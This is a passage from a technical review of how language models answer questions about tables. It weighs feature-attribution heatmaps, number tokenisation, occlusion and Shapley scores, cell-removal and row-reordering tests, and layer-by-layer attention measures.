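| Isotype control for VRP-HA | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| Dataset with the most genes | LungBeer | Prostate | LungStanford |

The routing question is the study's main example. It refers to a company's revenue table, in millions of dollars, where parentheses mark a decrease. These are the relevant rows, without the percentage columns:

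| | 2014 | 2013 | 2012 | Change from 2013 to 2014 | Change from 2012 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 2,223.9 | 2,318.0 | 2,037.6 | (94.1) | 280.4 |
| Total net revenues | 4,627.1 | 4,669.1 | 4,365.4 | (42.0) | 303.7 |

Mistral-Nemo's heatmap highlighted the year columns, while Llama's highlighted the start and end of the prompt and the word "Routing". Llama splits years into parts, such as 2014 into "201" and "4", and Borisova and colleagues assume that this makes it harder for the model to process small differences between numbers.

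Llama's mistake doesn't fit that explanation well. The figure 42.0 is in the right column but the wrong row. A model that mixed up the years should have chosen the right row but the wrong column and answered 280.4, the routing change for the previous year. The heatmap is misleading here too, since the high score on "Routing" would lead a reader to expect an answer from the routing row.

Another possible explanation is that Llama copied the last figure it read. In the dictionary, 42.0 was the table's last cell, because the conversion had dropped the three cells after it, and the scores were high at the end of the prompt. But Borisova and colleagues repeatedly found high scores at the start and end of prompts in their examples, so the pattern can't confirm this explanation. Moving the totals row to the middle of the table would be a better test.

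The conversion also left all the column names blank and broke the rows in the wrong places. The routing row began with three leftover header cells, followed by the label "Routing" and only the first four of its seven figures, ending with the 94.1.

The label "2014" was therefore no longer in the same position as the 2014 figures, but another "$ Change" label happened to be directly above the 94.1. Mistral-Nemo's answer cited the "Routing" row and the "$ Change" column, so the model may have read the figure there. It could also have subtracted 2,318.0 from 2,223.9, which gives the same result. High scores on the years fit both methods, because the model needs the years to choose the right change or the right pair of figures.

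The income question fits the tokenisation explanation better. Llama chose the right row but gave the figure for 2014 instead of 2013. Mistral-Nemo's scores for the two year columns were slightly higher than Llama's ("lighter blue" in the paper). Red marks high scores in these heatmaps, so both models' scores were probably low. A simpler possible explanation for the error is that the figure Llama gave, 1,153.3, is the first one after the label "U.S.". Llama wrote "2013" correctly in its answer, so it could at least copy the year from its two tokens.

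Yin and Neubig's contrastive scores would have suited this item. Llama had low confidence in the "1" that began its answer, and the correct answer would have begun with the token "914". Contrastive scores for "1" over "914" could have shown whether the years affected that choice, and Inseq supports contrastive targets.

For the VRP-HA question, the table listed two similar vaccines, VRP-neu with an isotype control of 0.10% and VRP-HA with 0.14%. Mistral-Nemo's heatmap gave more weight to the correct row. Llama took the value from the row above, with low confidence. Number splitting can't easily explain this error, because "10" and "14" are each a single token for Llama.

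### "Lung Beer" and the fourth digit

The gene question provides the best evidence for the tokenisation explanation. Llama's tokeniser splits the gene counts as follows:

| Dataset | Genes | Llama's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GIST | 1987 | 198, 7 |
| BreastBRCA (two rows) | 3226 | 322, 6 |
| Cutaneous | 3613 | 361, 3 |
| LungStanford | 918 | 918 |
| LungBeer | 4966 | 496, 6 |
| Prostate | 3958 | 395, 8 |

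Llama answered LungStanford, which has the fewest genes. Borisova and colleagues suggest that Llama compared 918 with 496 and ignored the final 6. Comparing only the first tokens across the whole column would give the same wrong answer, because 918 is the largest of them.

However, a model that compared the numbers as text, from the first digit onwards, would make the same mistake with any tokeniser, because 9 is larger than 4. Mistral-Nemo reads every digit as a separate token and also got this question wrong, so single-digit tokens were evidently not enough to find the largest number. It chose Prostate, which has the second-highest count and is in the last row.

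The heatmaps explain little here. Mistral-Nemo's heatmap showed almost no attribution in the LungBeer row. This could mean that the model did not use the row, but saturation could produce the same pattern. Llama's heatmap showed a slightly higher score for "Beer", although Llama named a different dataset. Both models had low confidence when they began to name a dataset.

### Dictionary and LaTeX

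The last two items each compare table formats using one model. Mistral-Nemo had to complete a sentence about a table of Australian football matches, all played on the same day in 1908. It gave the right season and date with the table formatted as a dictionary and as LaTeX. The heatmaps were very similar, with high scores for "August" and low scores for the LaTeX formatting commands.

Llama had to complete "the play [ENT] was performed in [ENT] and [ENT]" from a table of productions at a drama festival in Cyprus. The reference answer is *Medea*, Greece and Italy, because *Medea* is the only play with two entries. Llama answered *Electra*, Cyprus and Romania when the table was formatted as a dictionary, and *Electra*, Cyprus and Greece when it was formatted in LaTeX. *Electra* is in the first row, and its theatre company was from Romania. The reference sentence is wrong about the table, because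 the "country" column lists where each company was based and the table's title places the festival in Cyprus.

With the dictionary, Llama's heatmap often highlighted brackets, separators and punctuation. The formatting may have distracted the model, or the model may have been using the separators to work out rows and columns, which a model has to do in a serialised table. Neither the attribution scores nor the wrong answer shows which explanation is right. One could test this by changing the separators, keeping the cells the same, and seeing whether the answer changes.

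The two items also can't show how format and model interact, because each model had a different table, and Mistral-Nemo was right both times while Llama was wrong both times. The low scores for LaTeX commands may be typical of Mistral-Nemo, of LaTeX, or of an easy table in which every row has the same date.

### Weighing the authors' conclusion

Borisova and colleagues conclude that feature attribution helps reveal a model's uncertainty, its attention to table structure and relevant content, and differences in tokenisation. The evidence for uncertainty comes entirely from the log-probabilities. These were low for the key part of Llama's answer in all four ComTQA questions, but also for harmless choices, such as "provided" in Mistral-Nemo's routing answer. In the drama task, Llama gave *Electra* a noticeably lower probability with LaTeX than with the dictionary, although it was the wrong play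 in both cases. Six items are too few to establish how well log-probabilities predict errors.

Attribution could in principle help explain uncertainty, because Inseq can use entropy as the target, and the scores would then indicate which cells made the model more or less certain. The study, however, used Inseq only to score the answers and display log-probabilities beside them.

Differences in tokenisation are also visible without attribution, since anyone can run a tokeniser on "4966" and see where it splits the number. A heatmap makes the split easy to notice because it colours each token separately, but it doesn't show that the split affected the answer.

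Mistral-Nemo's scores tended to be higher for the relevant rows or columns when it answered correctly. But Llama was wrong on all five items for which the study shows its heatmaps, while Mistral-Nemo was right on four of its five. Differences between their heatmaps may therefore reflect the difference between right and wrong answers, or between the two models. A fairer comparison would use right and wrong answers from the same model. The study allows one such comparison, because Mistral-Nemo got the gene question wrong, and the decisive row had low scores there.

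The models differ in size and training as well as in tokeniser. Borisova and colleagues found no correlation between size and accuracy across their models, so size may matter less than it seems. Qwen2.5-3B was available and is a closer match for Llama, with about the same number of parameters and a ROUGE-L score of 0.22. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use single-digit tokens. Heatmaps for Qwen2.5-3B would have removed the difference in size but not in training.

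High scores at the start and end of prompts make single heatmaps harder to interpret. The table came last in every prompt, so its final rows may score highly whatever they contain. Models also tend to attend heavily to the first few tokens, regardless of their meaning. Researchers could estimate the effect of position by shuffling the rows several times and averaging the scores at each position. A cell would then stand out only if it scored higher than cells usually do in that position.

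Borisova and colleagues looked at individual items because, they argue, statistics for a whole dataset hide important details, especially when a model can write any text instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes. They also did so because they had limited computing power and limited space for heatmaps. They picked ComTQA for its short answers and LogicNLG because the models scored highest on it.

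The first reason is partly right. Averaging the score of the hundredth token over many tables would be meaningless, and no average would have revealed the damaged routing table. But other measures do work across tables, such as the share of attribution that falls on the correct row, and this could be computed for a few hundred questions without anyone looking at every heatmap. LogicNLG's high scores are also a weak reason to choose it. Llama's dictionary answer to the drama task got all three blanks wrong according to the reference, yet its completed sentence shares six of nine words with the reference sentence.

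The authors acknowledge that their observations rest on few examples, and they published the code for making more. Unlike Mudrakarta and colleagues, they did not follow up the heatmaps by changing the inputs. The heatmaps are best read as a source of hypotheses, the most specific of which is about tokenisation.

### What would settle the tokenisation question

Other research gives the tokenisation explanation some support. *IGC* (2025), which adds a calculator to a language model, found that Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left. The fourth digit of a number therefore always falls in the second token, and the first token alone doesn't reveal the number's size, since "496" may be the whole number or the start of 4,966 or 496,600. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites earlier experiments in which grouping from the right, or splitting numbers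 into single digits, improved arithmetic.

Some evidence also suggests that larger tokens need not be a handicap. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Llama 3 8B answered every simple addition and subtraction problem correctly, while Gemma 2 9B, which uses single digits, scored 98.5% on addition and 99.5% on subtraction. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) examined what models represent internally just before they write a three-digit sum. Llama-3, which has to produce all three digits as one token, represented each of them accurately. Mistral and Gemma represented mainly the first digit. None of these tasks involved searching a table for the largest number, so the results don't rule out the explanation for LungBeer.

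The most direct test would change the tokens but keep the text the same. Llama's tokeniser always splits 4966 into "496" and "6", but its vocabulary also contains the single digits, so researchers can feed the model "4", "9", "6", "6" instead. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) uses this approach and explains that, because the text is identical, any difference in the output must come from how it was split.

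*Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions were very robust to such unusual splits. Splitting text into single characters improved Llama-3.1's results by up to 14% on tasks that involve manipulating text or understanding code. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on character-level versions of four question-answering benchmarks without extra training, so the test is feasible on a model from the heatmap study.

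For the gene question, researchers would run Llama with 4966 split as "496, 6", as "4, 966" and as four single digits, splitting the other counts by the same rule. They would also need a control that splits some words unusually but leaves the numbers alone, in case unfamiliar tokens affect accuracy by themselves. Besides the final answer, they could compare the log-probabilities of "Beer" and "Stan" after "Lung", which could shift even if the answer stayed the same. They would repeat this on many tables, including some where the first token points to the right answer. If the explanation is correct, Llama's errors should be concentrated in the tables where the first token is misleading and become rarer with single digits.

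Changing one number in the table would help to separate the tokenisation explanation from a comparison of numbers as text. The next table shows which dataset Llama should choose under each explanation if LungStanford's count is changed:

| LungStanford's count | Compares first tokens only | Compares numbers as text | Compares whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 918 | LungStanford | LungStanford | LungBeer |
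| 418 | LungBeer | LungBeer | LungBeer |
| 91 | LungBeer | LungStanford | LungBeer |

Both faulty methods lead to the answer Llama gave with 918, but they lead to different answers with 91, because 91 is smaller than 496 yet starts with a larger digit. This version needs no special access to the model, so it would also work on closed models.

The number could also be written as "4,966", since the comma forces a break after the thousands. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that some models did arithmetic as well or better when the numbers had correctly placed commas. But adding a comma changes the text as well as the tokens, so an improvement would be weaker evidence about tokenisation. The income table already had a comma in 1,153.3, and Llama still chose the wrong figure.

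More capable models may no longer make the LungBeer mistake. Almost all the models in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) were perfect at sorting and at finding the smallest and largest numbers in a list. The test would still be worth running on Llama-3.2, because it would show whether a hypothesis drawn from a heatmap was right. Even a positive result would explain only some of Llama's errors, since its mistakes about routing revenue and VRP-HA came from reading the wrong row.

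## Removing cells and reordering rows to see whether the table is used

Borisova and colleagues did not change any tables to test what their heatmaps suggested. Changing the table is also an attribution method in its own right. Occlusion removes one cell at a time, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual formula. For an answer Y, a table C and a question X, the score of cell i is

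sᵢ = log P(Y | C, X) − log P(Y | C without i, X)

A positive score means that the answer becomes less likely without the cell.

A table cell can be removed in several ways, and the choice matters a good deal. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, treats how to remove a feature as a separate choice from what to measure and how to summarise it. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TabSHAP*, warn that deleting single tokens can turn "Age: 50" into "Age: 0", a false value. Their method deletes the field's name and value together, which works when every field has its own label. In the Markdown metro table, deleting Belmont's 2015 and its separator would push the 8 into the "Opened" column, so blanking the cell is safer. A blank cell may still be unusual input for the model, which also complicates the deletion tests in a later section.

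### Two cells that depend on each other

Occlusion can mislead when the effect of one cell depends on another. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, handle this by averaging over many combinations. Let v(S) be the value of the target when the model sees only the cells in S. Now add the cells one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of cell i is the average change when it joins:

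φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(cells before i, plus i) − v(cells before i)]

Suppose a table names a tournament's winner in two cells, and either is enough for the answer. Then v is 0 with neither cell and 1 with one or both. As the previous section showed, occlusion scores both cells 0. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the cells can be added. In each order, the first cell adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each cell scores 0.5.

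If the model needs both a number and its column header, because the row contains several numbers, then v is 1 when both cells are present and 0 otherwise. Removing either cell loses the answer, so occlusion gives each a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the value of the answer. In the Shapley calculation, whichever cell is added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1, so averaging over both orders again gives each cell 0.5.

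| Case | Occlusion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two duplicate cells is enough | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Header and cell are both needed | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Shapley values always add up to the difference between v with all the cells and v with none, a property similar to the completeness of Integrated Gradients. But they are identical in these two cases, even though removing one cell does no harm in the first and ruins the answer in the second. Occlusion gives different results for the two cases, so it is worth computing alongside Shapley values.

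Duplicates are a particular problem when researchers take a low occlusion score as a sign that the model answered from memory. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* converts positive scores into shares of their total. The method treats a passage as known from training if it gets less than an equal share, and treats every passage this way if no score is positive. Two duplicate cells would both score about 0, so the method would attribute the answer to training even though the table contained it twice. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents, where removing any one agent changes nothing once every agent has a clone.

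### The cost of Shapley values

A table with n cells has 2ⁿ subsets of cells to consider. *The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses WikiTableQuestions tables that average 10 rows and 5 columns. For a table with 50 cells, occlusion needs 50 extra runs of the model, while exact Shapley values need about 1.1 quadrillion.

Researchers therefore estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which cells can be added, as *TracLLM* (2025) explains. For a table with 50 cells, 100 orders still take about 5,000 runs per question. TabSHAP, which explains predictions about single table rows, tests at most 800 subsets. It scores a field by comparing the average result with and without that field, which Chaudhary and colleagues describe as a proxy for the full Shapley value.

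In *TextGenSHAP*, Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) reduced the computation needed for long text documents in two main ways. They scored whole documents first, then only the sentences in high-scoring documents, and finally only the words in high-scoring sentences. They also used a form of speculative decoding. An altered input often leads to an answer the model has already given, so their software checks for this in a single step and generates a new answer token by token only when there is no match.

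Computing ordinary Shapley values for the tokens of one example took 20.3 hours on T5-XXL, with ten documents and 100 random orders. Scoring in stages cut this to about 2 hours, and speculative decoding cut it to 1.1 hours. On the smaller T5-large, the time fell from 12.3 hours to 10 minutes. Scoring whole documents took less than 10 seconds on a third model, which processes each document separately, so most of the computation can be reused.

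Enouen and colleagues did not test tables, but one could score rows first and then the cells in the highest-scoring rows. This would suit a question about a single row better than one like "Which city has the most stations?", where the evidence is spread over a whole column and each row might score too low for its cells to be scored.

### Removing the evidence in FREB-TQA

A simpler approach is to remove the evidence from every table in a dataset and count how many answers are still correct. Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2024) did this in *FREB-TQA* with six systems, all now old. TAPEX and OmniTab are end-to-end models trained to answer table questions. TaPas and Binder are pipelines. TaPas selects cells and an operation such as a sum, and Binder uses GPT-3.5 to write a database query, then runs it. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are general language models, though Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 2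 further for the task.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WikiTableQuestions, for questions that require comparing or combining cells:

| System | Original table | Relevant cells removed | Table removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX | 52.3 | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| OmniTab | 58.1 | 12.6 | 7.8 |
| TaPas | 47.0 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| Binder | 45.7 | 11.6 | 6.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.1 | 16.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama 2 | 35.9 | 11.9 | 7.4 |

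All six systems depended heavily on the relevant cells. Zhou and colleagues conclude that TaPas relies most on cell values because it scored lowest without the relevant cells. Its design partly explains that score, since it answers by selecting cells and so has little opportunity to give a memorised answer. GPT-3.5 kept the most accuracy without the relevant cells, but not necessarily because it had memorised the answers. The remaining cells can narrow down the options, and the language model used to identify the relevant cells may have missed some.

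The test also exposed a bias toward a common answer, unrelated to knowledge of the world. On TAT-QA, a dataset about companies' financial reports, removing the relevant cells cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Binder from over 36% to below 2%. TAPEX and OmniTab started at only about 10% and kept more than half of that, but every answer they still got right was "2019", which is common in the dataset.

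### Memorised answers to questions about Wikipedia tables

Removing a cell shows whether a model can answer without it. Replacing the cell with a false value also shows whether the model follows the table when it contradicts what the model may remember. Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, tried both on 12 open models released in 2023 and 2024. Six were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and six were large, with 47 to 71 billion. These are the average shares of answers that exactly matched the reference on WikiTableQuestions:

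| What the model received | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Answer replaced with a plausible false one | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Answer replaced with a random string | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Answer deleted from the table | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| No table | 0.06 | 0.02 |

In one example, the question is about the first venue of the Asian Games in a table of an athlete's results. The answer is "Bangkok, Thailand", which the plausible edit changes to "Beijing". After this edit, the model is right only if it answers "Beijing".

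With no table, the large models correctly answered 6% of questions in WikiTableQuestions, which must come from memory or guessing. They scored 1% on TAT-QA and zero on SCITAB, a set of claims about scientific tables. Bhandari and colleagues infer from this contrast that familiarity with Wikipedia may inflate scores on WikiTableQuestions. The lower TAT-QA score could also arise because an exact financial figure is harder to guess than a small count or a country. SCITAB is a classification task, so a model that guessed labels should sometimes be right. A score of zero suggests that the models did not give usable answers.

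Deleting only the answer tests whether the rest of the table helps a model recall it. The three edits cover only the 141 questions whose answer appears in the table, compared with 204 for the other conditions, so a difference of 0.01 means little. The rest of the table apparently helped very little, since the large models scored 0.07 with the answer deleted, roughly a fifth of the 0.35 or so they had scored on those 141 questions before the edits.

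Replacing the answer with a plausible false one lowered accuracy by about 0.14, which is half the loss from deleting the answer but twice the 0.07 that the models scored without it. Memory could explain a loss of this size even if the models could rarely produce the answer on their own, because partial knowledge may help a model pick the right cell when the true answer is there. The edit can also make the question harder or invalidate it. ChatGPT wrote each false answer from the question and the data type, without seeing the table. If a question asks for the highest attendance and the edit lowers that figure, another cell becomes the correct answer. Counting how often the models gave the original answer would separate memory from these other causes, but the study reports only average accuracy.

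The random string overwrites the true answer just as completely, but it lowered the score by a further 0.07. Memory is unlikely to explain that extra drop. The models may have been less likely to give a strange string as an answer, or may have copied it with a small mistake, which exact match counts as wrong.

Other tests look for memorised tables directly, for instance by asking a model to complete part of a dataset. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) cites work that found strong memorisation of Iris and Wine, two small datasets often used in teaching. But *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) argues that tests of word-for-word memory are often too coarse to show whether a benchmark score is inflated. Changing the answer in the table measures the effect on accuracy itself.

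### Changed facts and newer models

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, ran a more careful version of this test on newer models. They made two copies of a football database, one with real facts and one in which they had swapped facts such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' citizenship. The changes were consistent across tables, and a program computed the correct answer for each copy. This avoids the problem of edits that spoil the question. The 214 pairs of questions cover three levels: reading one row, following a link between tables, and reasoning over several rows, often with dates. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows accuracy in percent with the real facts, followed by accuracy with the changed ones:

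| Model | One row | Linked tables | Several rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 84.8 | 77.0 → 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 → 96.7 | 89.9 → 69.6 | 66.2 → 55.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 → 68.9 | 78.5 → 35.4 | 40.5 → 31.1 |

The three newer models read single cells almost perfectly even when the information was false. The older Llama lost about 20 points on the same questions. So the large loss in Bhandari and colleagues' study is probably weak evidence of how current models handle simple lookups.

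Wang and Liu conclude that models fall back on prior knowledge more as the reasoning gets harder. The step from one row to linked tables supports this for most models, but the next step does not. Of the ten models, only GPT-5.4-Mini had an accuracy loss that grew at both steps. Wang and Liu point out that weak models have little accuracy left to lose on the hardest questions, but Gemini scored 94.6% on them and its loss still did not grow. The hardest questions may also involve fewer changed facts, since the transfer records were the same in both copies.

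Wang and Liu read some of the models' explanations and found that many used real-world facts to justify wrong answers. This is better evidence that the models answered from memory than the loss of accuracy is. They have not yet tested the models without any tables or counted how many wrong answers match the real database, though they plan to do both. They also did not tell the models to reason step by step, which might have reduced the losses.

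### Reordering rows and columns

Unlike removing cells, reordering rows leaves all the evidence in the table, so it tests whether a system relies on row order. In a table sorted from most votes to fewest, a system can find who received the fewest by taking the last row, as Neural Programmer found the nation with the most gold medals by taking the first. Zhou and colleagues moved the relevant rows to random positions and counted how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a system relies on sorted rows, its accuracy should fall more on questions with words such as "least" than on others.

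Reordering the rows changed 11.0% of TaPas's answers to comparison questions and 4.0% of its answers to other questions. For Llama 2, it changed 17.1% and 12.9%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that all six systems use such shortcuts, but the difference for the other four was between 0.2 and 1.4 points, which is too small to support that. TaPas had the largest difference, although it did best when cells were removed.

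Turning rows into columns hurt performance much more. On questions that need only one cell, GPT-3.5 lost 17 points and Llama 2 lost 31, while the end-to-end and pipeline systems lost between 52 and 61. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was trained on a wider variety of tables.

*The Power of Order* tested stronger models on WikiTableQuestions after removing questions that depend on row order. Gemini-2.5 scored every answer, including its own, from 0 to 1 for agreement with the reference answer.

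| Order of the table | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Rows reversed | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Columns reversed | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| One random order of rows and columns | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Worst of 20 random orders | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The result for a single random order is the most useful of these. Taking the worst of 20 attempts would lower the score even if row order had no effect, as long as answers varied between runs. Running the original table 20 times and taking the worst result would show how much of the drop comes from that variation.

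*The Power of Order* found that reordering columns had a larger effect than reordering rows. It suggests this may be because moving columns changes the text of every row, whereas moving rows leaves each row's text intact. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern, but Bhandari and colleagues found the opposite. Their large models' score fell from 0.36 to 0.35 with reordered columns and to 0.30 with reordered rows. They do not mention removing questions about row order, which made up around 10% of WikiTableQuestions by Zhou and colleagues' count, so some of their reference answers may have been wrong after the rows moved.

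Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) also found effects of row order in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*. They had three models look for faulty rows that could affect an answer, such as rows with missing values. GPT-5 Mini found all of them in 43.9% of cases when they were near the top of the table and 60.6% when they were near the bottom. Qwen Plus and MiniMax-M2.5 also did better when the faulty rows were near the bottom, each by about 12 points. Spreading the faulty rows out reduced success by 8 to 16 points. Zhou and colleagues found that older systems did worse when the row with the answer was further down, so the best position may depend on the model and task.

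Giving a model a separate description of the table's structure does not remove its sensitivity to order. *RoTA* (2026) supplies this description alongside the text and keeps it unchanged when the text is reordered, but its accuracy still fell from 65.4% to 57.3% when both rows and columns moved. Only 55% of its predictions stayed the same. Since the correct answer does not depend on the order, disagreement between a model's answers under different orders can also be used to measure its confidence, as a later section describes.

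### Attention entropy and lost accuracy

Bhandari and colleagues also measured how layout changes affect attention in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each attention head, they computed the entropy of its attention weights, which is higher when the head spreads its attention over more tokens. On WikiTableQuestions, the kinds of layout change that altered entropy more also tended to reduce accuracy more. The Spearman correlation between the two effects, which compares their rankings and is 1 when the rankings agree completely, was 0.90 (p = 0.037).

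This correlation apparently rests on five points: reordered rows, reordered columns, a transposed table, and a transposed table with reordered rows or columns. The captions of related plots mention five structural changes, and with five points the usual approximation gives p = 0.037 for a correlation of 0.90. But that approximation is poor with so few points. A correlation of 0.90 means that the two rankings differ only by one swap of neighbours. Of the 120 possible rankings, 5 give a correlation of at least 0.90 and 5 give −0.90 or lower, so the exact two-sided p-value is 10/120, or 0.083, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

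The correlation was strongest in the middle layers, but this finding is based on the same five points. The model has 1,024 heads, and about 43 of them would reach a correlation of 0.90 or more by chance. The two heads the study singles out don't fit the pattern, because the one with a strong correlation is in the first layer and the one with almost no correlation is in layer 19 of 32. Layer averages also peak in the middle, which is somewhat better evidence.

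Bhandari and colleagues extended the analysis to 18 combinations of six small models and three datasets. The correlation was positive in nearly all of them, and strongest in models trained to follow instructions or chat. This pattern is more convincing than the single p-value, though the models are closely related and the layout changes were the same. The SCITAB results add little because the small models' average accuracy on that dataset changed by at most 0.002, so there was almost no loss to explain.

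Even a reliable correlation would not show that the change in attention caused the errors. A drastic change of layout could alter attention and, separately, make it harder for the model to match cells with their headers. The failure could also cause the change in attention, since a model that doesn't find the right cell in its early layers might then spread its attention more widely in later ones. And because each point is an average over many questions, the correlation doesn't show that the model got the questions with the largest change in entropy wrong.

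Entropy also doesn't measure where the attention goes. A head that puts 70% of its attention on the right cell can have the same entropy as one that puts 70% on a wrong cell. *The Power of Order* measured attention to individual cells in one example, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to find the competition with the largest average attendance. After a harmful reordering, attention to the cell naming the correct competition fell from 0.0149 to 0.0032. This is consistent with the model losing track of the evidence. But this is one case, and the attack had searched for an order that made the correct answer unlikely, so again attention and accuracy changed together. To separate them, researchers have to keep the table the same and change the attention, for example by blocking it inside the model.

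## Attention to table cells, layer by layer

In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how attention to the table changes from layer to layer, then ran such a blocking test. A language model is a stack of layers, each with its own attention heads. Each layer adds what its heads gather to a running list of numbers for each token, so later layers build on earlier ones.

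The study covers 16 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, some general and others further trained on tables. Three are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The 2,000 test items come equally from four benchmarks. WikiTableQuestions, HiTab and AIT-QA contain questions about tables, and TabFact contains statements about tables that the model must judge true or false.

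Each prompt consists of a short system prompt with general instructions, then the table in Markdown, then the question. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Because the table comes before the question, the model processes the table's tokens without any information from the question. It can identify the relevant cells only when it processes the tokens of the question and the answer.

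### Three measures

Wang and colleagues calculate three measures for each layer from the attention that generated tokens give to the prompt. Let αʰᵢⱼ be the weight that head h gives to prompt token j at generated token i, with N generated tokens and K heads.

The segment attention ratio is the share of attention that goes to one part of the prompt, S:

D(S) = (1 / NK) Σᵢ Σₕ [ Σⱼ∈S αʰᵢⱼ / Σₘ∈prompt αʰᵢₘ ]

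The ratios for the system prompt, table and question add up to one because their denominator is the total attention to the prompt, which excludes attention to the answer so far.

Table attention entropy measures how widely attention spreads within the table. It pools all the heads into one distribution over the table's tokens, then averages the entropy of that distribution over the generated tokens:

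pᵢ(j) = Σₕ αʰᵢⱼ / Σₘ∈table Σₕ αʰᵢₘ

E = −(1 / N) Σᵢ Σⱼ∈table pᵢ(j) log pᵢ(j)

Bhandari and colleagues instead computed entropy for each head separately, which can give a very different result. If one head attends only to "Belmont" in the metro table and another only to "8", each head has an entropy of zero, but the pooled distribution is split evenly between the two tokens and has an entropy of 1 bit. A layer can therefore have high pooled entropy even if every head in it is sharply focused.

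The value-weighted contribution estimates how much a part of the prompt adds to the model's calculation. From each token j, head h collects a vector vʰⱼ, a list of numbers computed from that token, and multiplies it by the attention weight. The contribution of S is the length (L2 norm) of the sum of these vectors:

C(S) = (1 / NK) Σᵢ ‖ Σⱼ∈S Σₕ αʰᵢⱼ vʰⱼ ‖

This length shows how much S changed the calculation, but not whether the change favoured the right answer.

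All three measures average over every generated token, which is a weakness. The models had to answer in a fixed format, such as {"answer": ["China"]}, so most of the output is brackets, quotation marks and the word "answer". The averages may reflect attention during formatting more than attention when the model names the country.

### Attention sinks

Outside the middle layers, the system prompt has a higher attention ratio than the table or the question, but its contribution is low in every layer. It is the same for every item and comes before the table, so it can't contain information about the table. Wang and colleagues explain this mismatch as an attention sink, a token or group of tokens that draws a lot of attention but supplies little information.

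Sinks are possible because a head's attention weights must add up to one. When no token is relevant, a head can still put most of its attention on a token whose vector is very short, which adds little to the head's output. The start of the prompt is a convenient place for this because every later token can attend to it. In an invented example, a head gives a weight of 0.6 to the first token, whose vector has a length of 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a table cell, whose vector has a length of 3. The first token gets six times as much attention as the cell, but it adds a vector of length 0.06, while the cell adds one of length 0.3.

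Raw attention weights are therefore a poor attribution score for comparing the table with the rest of the prompt. They are safer for comparing cells with each other, although the cells' vectors can also differ in length.

### Scan, focus and amplification

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the table's share of attention is highest in the earliest layers, then falls, and rises to a smaller peak around layers 10 to 15. Within the table, attention is first spread over nearly all the cells, then narrows, with entropy lowest at layers 10 and 14, and then widens again. The table's contribution keeps growing and peaks near the last layers.

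Wang and colleagues describe this as three phases: the model scans the table broadly, focuses on the relevant cells, and then amplifies those cells' influence on the answer. They report the same pattern in all 16 models. In larger models, the second peak comes deeper in the network and the focused phase covers more layers. The mixture-of-experts models fit the pattern less closely, because their attention covers some of the cells first, then spreads to the whole table, and then narrows.

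The main example is the question "which nation won the most gold medals?" about figure skating at the Asian Winter Games. These are the top four rows, without the silver and bronze columns:

| Rank | Nation | Gold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | China | 13 | 35 |
| 2 | Japan | 7 | 24 |
| 3 | Uzbekistan | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | Kazakhstan | 2 | 4 |

In layer 14, Llama's attention concentrated on the cell "China" and the column header "Gold". Llama may have found the right column and chosen the right nation, but China is also in the top row, has rank 1 and won the most medals overall. A model that simply took the top row, as Neural Programmer did on almost the same question, would also attend to "China".

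The model also has to attend to "China" to copy the name into its answer, however it chose the country. It could have compared the medal counts earlier, while processing the question, and the three measures would not show this because they cover only generated tokens. A better test would move China to another row, change the ranks, and give a different nation the highest total. If attention still went to "China", the gold medals would be a more likely reason.

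### Blocking attention to the table

To test whether attention to the table affects the answers, Wang and colleagues set it to zero in one quarter of the layers at a time. They tested five models on three benchmarks, with tables in both Markdown and HTML. Blocking either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. The models normally answer about 57% to 71% of the items correctly, so they lost nearly all of their accuracy.

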